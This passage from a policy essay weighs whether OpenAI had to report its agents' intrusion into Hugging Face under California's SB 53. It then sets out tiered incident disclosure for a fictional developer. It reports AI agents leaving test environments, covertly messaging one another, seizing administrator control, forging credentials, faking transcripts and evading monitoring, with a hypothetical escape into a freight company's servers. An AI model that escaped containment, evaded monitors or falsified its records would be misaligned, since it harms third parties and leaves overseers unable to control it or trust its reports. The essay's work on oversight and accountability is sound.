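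The definition excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Goyal and colleagues describe the exclusion more broadly, saying the law covers model behavior "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt anything that happens during a test. ExploitGym is designed to elicit attacks on an assigned piece of software, not to find out whether a model will forge its developer's credentials, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking in general, but it had told the agents to use only the specified flaw.

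It is hard to say whether the intrusion meets SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and this was such an attack. OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the agents took a few datasets and some code, and the law's threshold is mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could also say that it never meant to release the research model, and that its standard product settings made such attacks over 100 times rarer in preliminary experiments.

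So a report was arguably due, and LawAI's uncertainty fits the text better than a definite no. Snow also answered before the most relevant evidence was public. The outside team had not yet found the faked transcripts, and OpenAI did not publish its full account of the forged credentials until 16 days later.

A report would not have reached the state any faster than the news did. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so the 15-day deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after its public post. But OpenAI published that post voluntarily, and another company in the same position could read Snow's answer as permission to say nothing. New York's new office could make a rule stating whether an attack like this one counts under New York law.

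## A worked set of disclosure tiers for one developer

Whether OpenAI owed California a report on the Hugging Face intrusion depends on how one reads a single clause of SB 53. A developer could avoid that argument by deciding in advance what each audience receives and when. Existing rules and practices provide most of what such a scheme needs.

| Rule or practice | Recipient | Depth | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks | Redaction |
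|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Five audiences | A level from 0 to 5 for each | The company chooses to apply it | None | An assessor, who marks each property present or absent | Left to the company |
| US crash-reporting order | NHTSA, then the public | Facts and a narrative of the crash | A crash within 30 seconds of automation being on | 5 days if serious | NHTSA, using police records and news | Three fields, hidden from the public on request |
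| ChatGPT release notes | Users | Often a few sentences | A change OpenAI decides to announce | None | Nobody | OpenAI chooses what to include |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Summaries of risk assessments, from large developers | A new or substantially modified model | Release | Nobody routinely | The company redacts and describes the cuts |
| EU model report | AI Office | Full test results with random examples | A model's release in the EU | Release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Only for national security |
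| EU incident report | AI Office | Chain of events, then root cause | A listed harm | 2 to 15 days, then updates | AI Office | Only where other EU law requires it |
| SB 53 incident report | Office of Emergency Services | A short statement | A critical safety incident | 15 days | The same office | Confidential |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR, then the public | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic's agreement | None | METR | Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
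| Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, then the public | About 1,300 transcripts, but no access to the main model | OpenAI's agreement | None | The researchers | OpenAI could remove anything non-public |

In every row, the company either writes the first account or decides what outsiders may see. Most of the legal duties begin only when a company releases a model or somebody suffers harm, so outsiders rarely hear about a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Under the EU's Code, a near miss is a reason to update a model report, but a model still in testing may have no report to update. None of the AI rules in the table requires a developer to warn an organization attacked by the developer's model.

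The rows differ most in who can check the company's account. The AI Office receives nearly everything and can obtain access to the model, but the public sees little of what the office learns. METR and the Hugging Face investigators published their findings, but they saw the evidence only because the companies gave them access. Nobody in the table has both a right to detailed evidence about an AI model and a duty to publish what it shows.

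### Kolt and colleagues' proposal

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed matching information to recipients before any of these AI laws took effect. They divided what a developer knows into three categories:

- **Development and deployment:** training methods, computing power, upcoming training runs and how people use the model. Only governments receive this.
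- **Risks and harms:** test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts receive this.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards, security standards and staff screening, including occasions when the company's procedures failed. The same three groups receive this.

One event can therefore produce two reports. Other developers would learn what a model did in an incident, but not its architecture or training data. The proposal counts unauthorized access to a network as a cybersecurity incident regardless of how much damage it causes, so it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion far more clearly than SB 53 does.

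Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. This works well for ordinary safety lessons, but badly for an urgent flaw in software that every developer uses. If a company outside the arrangement isn't warned, the flaw may harm bystanders who had no say in whether the company joined.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model can be both a capability and a safeguard. They also leave open whether a number of days or a capability threshold should trigger a report. Users, customers and bystanders are not among the recipients. Three of the ten co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and developers benefit from keeping training details from competitors, although the proposal does give those details to governments.

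The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, asked the AI Office for a broader scheme, with different levels of disclosure for audiences including downstream users. The EU's documentation form later set different levels for three recipients. Neither the proposal nor the form specifies what an accident investigator should get.

### Tiers for a fictional developer

Pellworth is a fictional company used here to illustrate the tiers. It earns $2 billion a year from a chatbot, a coding agent and sales of model access to other businesses. It trains models above the state laws' threshold, and its staff use new models for weeks before customers can.

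As in IEEE 7001, a checker marks each level as present or absent. Each level here includes the ones before it.

| Audience | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Pellworth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | AI notice; dated note of every change in behavior | One page of known faults and untested behaviors | Record of an agent's actions, written by separate software | Explanations with a published, independently checked accuracy rate | 3 |
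| The public, including bystanders | Safety framework and model card | Direct warnings to victims; public incident accounts; summary of internal use every 90 days | All test questions, answers and transcripts | Not defined | 2 |
| Downstream providers | Intended uses, limits and hardware needs | Fault, bias and security results, with and without safeguards; incident notices | Test logs and unreleased versions | Not defined | 2 |
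| Regulators | Risk summaries and incident notices | Unredacted model report with random test examples | File on internal models and near misses, every 90 days and whenever a more capable model enters internal use | Live access to company systems | 3 |
| Auditors | Black-box access, policies and written statements | Gray-box access, interviews, and samples the auditor draws from complete records | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | Not defined | 2 |
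| Investigators | Time-stamped log that the model can't alter | The model's written reasoning and a second record, such as network traffic | Interviews and supervised reruns of the same model, on questions the investigators choose | Unrestricted search of company systems | 3 |

**Users** get level 3 because an agent can delete files or send messages, and a record of those actions lets the user find any damage. Level 4 would require trustworthy explanations, which models cannot yet reliably give. Pellworth can offer explanations with a warning label, but it gets no credit for them.

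The user tier is also the easiest to satisfy without informing anyone. Pellworth could publish a page of faults in language that nobody understands, and a checker who only confirmed that the page existed would pass it. The checker could instead show the page to twenty users and ask which of five tasks the model does badly. If fewer than fifteen users identified most of the weak tasks, the page would count as absent. This test would add a few days to each release. Pellworth might also write its pages to suit the test, so the checker should choose the tasks and change them each time.

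**The public** gets level 2. Publishing level 3 would put answers to weapons questions online and expose the weaknesses of organizations that a model had broken into. But tiers also give a company a respectable excuse to withhold embarrassing facts, because it can always say that the regulator has them.

Pellworth therefore publishes a log that lists, for every redaction, the kind of information removed, the reason, the outsiders who have read the original and the date the redaction expires. SB 53 already requires a description and a justification. The names of the outside readers matter more, because the public can use them to see whether anyone independent is able to object. Pellworth has to persuade the regulator if it wants to extend a redaction. Keeping the log takes staff time. An entry can also hint at a secret, so the regulator may approve vaguer wording for a few entries.

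**Downstream providers** get level 2, which includes the information on bias that the EU's form reserves for authorities. They don't get test logs or unreleased versions, because Pellworth has thousands of business customers and some of them build rival models. A customer can test the released model in its own product, and would usually learn more from that than from Pellworth's logs.

**Regulators** get level 3, because most of the risk from an unreleased model comes from how the company uses it. Level 4 would give them more data than their small staffs could read, and live connections to every developer would also give thieves more ways to break in.

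Even a level 3 file would be worth stealing. Pellworth can send most of it but keep the most dangerous parts, such as answers to weapons questions and details of its monitoring, in a secure room on its premises. It can also give biological material to one agency and cybersecurity material to another, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. Officials would lose time traveling to the room and could not easily compare the material there with other companies' files. Pellworth might also learn what they were investigating from what they asked to see, so someone outside the company should run the room.

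A lack of staff is harder to fix. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that information does little good if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want states to share it with federal officials, and point out that the EU's AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with countries outside the EU. But each new recipient makes a leak more likely, so sharing can't replace hiring people who can interpret the files. If ten analysts cost $250,000 a year each and five developers split the bill equally, each developer would pay $500,000, about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit. A regulator that depends on developers' fees may become reluctant to upset them, so the law should set the fee.

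**Auditors** get level 2, which roughly matches Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. It is deep enough to check whether Pellworth follows its own procedures, whereas a full level 3 audit takes years. The auditor, not the company, draws the samples. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, records that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from the New York and California bills before they became law. Outside Illinois, this tier would therefore still be mostly voluntary.

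**Investigators** get level 3 because written reasoning alone can mislead them, and rerunning the model lets them test its explanation. They don't get an unrestricted search, which could expose millions of users' conversations that have nothing to do with the accident. If investigators believe Pellworth is hiding something, they can ask a regulator or court to order a wider search.

### A model release

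Suppose Pellworth's staff start using a model called P5 on January 11, 2027, and the company releases it on March 1. Pellworth owes the regulator a file in January, when internal use begins. If it had to report only at the end of each quarter, the file could arrive after customers had started using the model.

Pellworth knows far more about P5 by March 1 than belongs in the model card. The findings below are invented.

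| What Pellworth knows | In the model card | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| P5 invents a source in 4% of legal answers, up from 2% for the previous model | Both figures and the test method | Users: a plain warning in the release note and on the page of faults |
| Hidden instructions hijack the agent in 3% of attempts with filters on and 38% with them off | Both figures | Downstream providers: results by type of attack. Regulators: the attacks that worked |
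| P5 beats the expert average on a virology test | Both scores, the question format and the decision on the risk threshold | Regulators: random questions and answers |
| Training took 3.4 × 10^26 operations | "More than 10^26 operations" | Regulators: the figure itself |
| People reviewed 63% of the changes P5 made to training code | "About 60%", with the review method | Regulators and auditors: the stages that nobody reviews |
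| A tester found a way around the internal monitoring | The existence of the flaw, and whether Pellworth has fixed it | Regulators and auditors: how it works |
| An agent got past one network barrier before a second stopped it | A sentence on the near miss | Regulators: a notice within 72 hours of discovery. Investigators: the saved logs |

The card is therefore fairly short, and people who need more detail know who has it. A user worried about legal advice reads one page. A company building a legal product learns that the filters matter a lot, which it might have missed if the card gave only the 3% figure.

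The risk is that the versions diverge. Pellworth could tell the public that hidden instructions "rarely" succeed and give the 38% figure only to the regulator. Each statement would be true in some setting, just as Cruise's first account of its crash was true up to the moment the car stopped.

For each release, a named executive signs a consistency statement saying that someone who had read Pellworth's fullest account would accept every shorter one as a fair summary. The statement lists any known exceptions. The auditor then picks ten facts and checks them in every version. A version that said "rarely" would fail, because it would badly mislead a downstream provider that switched off the filters.

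Executives who have to sign such a statement may tell their staff to write vaguely, since a vague summary is hard to call unfair. The tiers limit this by requiring specific figures. The statement also takes time when a release is busiest, although a company that can't find an executive willing to sign probably isn't ready to publish.

### An incident at 24 hours, 72 hours, 15 days and 60 days

At 9 a.m. on May 3, 2027, Pellworth's security staff discover that an agent left a test environment overnight. It used a leaked password to enter a freight company's servers and copied a customer list. The agent was running on P5, which is commercially available.

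The deadlines start when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect that a model has entered an outside system without permission or defeated a control meant to contain it. Nobody has to decide first whether the event increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws for requiring companies to answer questions like that before they report, even though reports are meant to help answer them.

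| Deadline | Recipient | What Pellworth provides |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: May 4 | The freight company | What the agent took, which systems it entered and which passwords to change |
| | Future investigators | Saved logs, network records and a copy of the model, which Pellworth keeps |
| | Police or a safety agency, if anyone is in danger | The location and nature of the danger |
| 72 hours: May 6 | Regulators | One page on what happened, what Pellworth doesn't know, whether testing has stopped and whether it can still shut the model down |
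| | Downstream providers and users | Whether the products they use are affected, and what to do |
| 15 days: May 18 | The public | A dated account of what the model did to the freight company, which it names only with permission |
| | Regulators | A fuller report, with the evidence behind the public account |
| | Other developers | A technical warning about the weakness in the test environment |
| 60 days: July 2 | The public and regulators | The investigators' findings on the cause, the questions still open and a list of corrections |

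**At 24 hours**, Pellworth first stops the agent, then copies the affected systems before repairing them. According to act legal, the European Commission reasons that this can't wait because early signs of an incident are scattered and companies easily lose or overwrite them. The EU's incident rules for high-risk AI systems provide a legal precedent. Under those rules, according to the law firm Freshfields, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

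A duty to preserve logs creates privacy and security risks, because the copies may contain the freight company's customer data and the saved model is the same one that broke in. Pellworth should encrypt the logs and the model, require two people to unlock them, and delete them once the investigators and any court no longer need them.

**At 72 hours**, the page for regulators rightly has many gaps. It would meet New York's and Illinois's deadlines for critical safety incidents, if this event qualified under their laws, and would come before the EU's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The question about shutting down the model comes from an earlier draft of SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident.

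Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, so that staff can focus on limiting the damage. They suggest sending a simple notice first when a full report would get in the way. A one-page report is that kind of notice, and two hours of an engineer's time seems little to spend on telling a regulator whether the tests are still running.

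Pellworth's lawyers may still worry that an early report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors that would protect companies from liability arising from reporting. The European Commission already says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A broad safe harbor would go too far, because it could leave the freight company without compensation. The law could instead stop a plaintiff from using the report itself as proof of fault, while leaving the company liable for what it did. A company that reported late or falsely would lose the protection.

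**At 15 days**, Pellworth names itself in the public account. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some reports to protect their reputations, though not from the versions that governments receive. They accept that readers may guess the name anyway. There are so few frontier developers that anonymity would mostly cast suspicion on the others.

Suppose Pellworth's first explanation is that the agent mistook the freight company for part of the test. Investigators then rerun P5 with clearer signs that the freight company is real, and the agent breaks in almost as often. **At 60 days**, Pellworth publishes this result beside its original explanation, which stays online with a correction. Pellworth's deadline runs from discovery, unlike the EU's deadline for a final report, so Pellworth can't postpone it by leaving the case unresolved. If the investigators haven't finished,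 they publish what they know and what they are waiting for.

### The tiers and the Hugging Face intrusion

The same tiers would have required these disclosures from OpenAI in 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had learned | What the tiers would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were scanning the internal network and leaving each other messages in a software store | Save the logs; notify regulators by June 30 |
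| July 5–6 | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | Notify regulators again within 72 hours; warn the software's maker, as OpenAI did |
| July 20 | The agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Warn Hugging Face by July 21; notify regulators by July 23; publish an account by August 4 and findings on the cause by September 18 |

The June 30 notice could have made the biggest difference. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. A short-staffed regulator probably wouldn't have intervened in that time. But someone senior would have had to approve a page describing the message board and stating whether testing would continue. Writing the notice might have alerted the leaders who didn't know about the board, even if no regulator had read it.

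This depends on the on-call staff recognizing that they had something to report, but they had advised that the test did not need to stop. A trigger based on events would help, because "agents in separate test environments are exchanging messages" is easier to recognize than "a serious incident". It would also produce many notices. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and The Decoder notes that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. At two hours each, 80 one-page notices would take OpenAI about 160 hours. A regulator could group similar notices and read closely only those that described something new.

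OpenAI's technical report traced the warning signs back to its research environment, more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop. The regular file covering April to June might not have reached a regulator until the attack was over, so near misses like this also need the 72-hour deadline. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. If OpenAI knew about that at the time, the tiers would have required it to warn the site's owner within a day and tell the public before the end of June.

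Hugging Face would have gained little from the right to a warning, because OpenAI contacted the company on the same day that it made the connection. Other victims might have gained more. The agents had also taken over a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and that customer would have had the same right. OpenAI put the question of whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone else out of scope, so Wijk and colleagues could not examine it, but Pellworth's investigator tier would have allowed them to ask.

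Under these tiers, regulators would have had a record of the intrusion instead of having to guess. The National (2026) asked the FBI on July 23 whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the intrusion, and the FBI declined to comment. Pellworth's 72-hour notice would have been due that day. The scheme should also require the company to publish the date it notified each agency, which would not help an attacker.

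Under these tiers, the public would have known when to expect answers. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to publish a technical report but gave no timeline. OpenAI published one on August 26, 37 days after it linked its agents to the intrusion and within the 60-day limit. The tiers would mainly have added an earlier account, due by August 4.

That account could have answered several of the questions Arnold and Llerena raised in July, such as what instructions the agents had and how their safeguards differed from those on public models. Regulators would already have heard whether OpenAI planned to restart its tests. Details of how the agents escaped could have stayed confidential until OpenAI and its suppliers fixed the flaws.

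The investigators' work would have changed most. They would have had the time of every action and could have drawn their own samples from the first visit. A log that the agents could not access would have shown which command actually ran when a transcript contained a faked result. The investigators could also have rerun the research model under supervision to see whether agents still joined the attack when the agents believed nobody would check for cheating.

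A consistency statement would have helped with the conflicting accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, yet the two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI could have kept its own explanation, but it would have had to list the disagreement, give its evidence, and identify which logs its monitors read.

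With these tiers in place, OpenAI's monitoring would still have missed the attack on Hugging Face, and a company can't report what it hasn't detected. The tiers also would not have removed the impossible tasks from the test or changed what the model had learned in training. The investigators would still have needed AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, which introduces errors.

The tiers would also have needed enforcement to work. At California's hearing on the intrusion in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Pellworth's scheme is voluntary, so the company could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient. A legislature could make the tiers binding and fine a company for each day a notice was late, as the US crash-reporting order does. Companies would then send some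 wrong or trivial notices, so the penalties should apply to late or dishonest reports, not to early ones that turn out to be mistaken.
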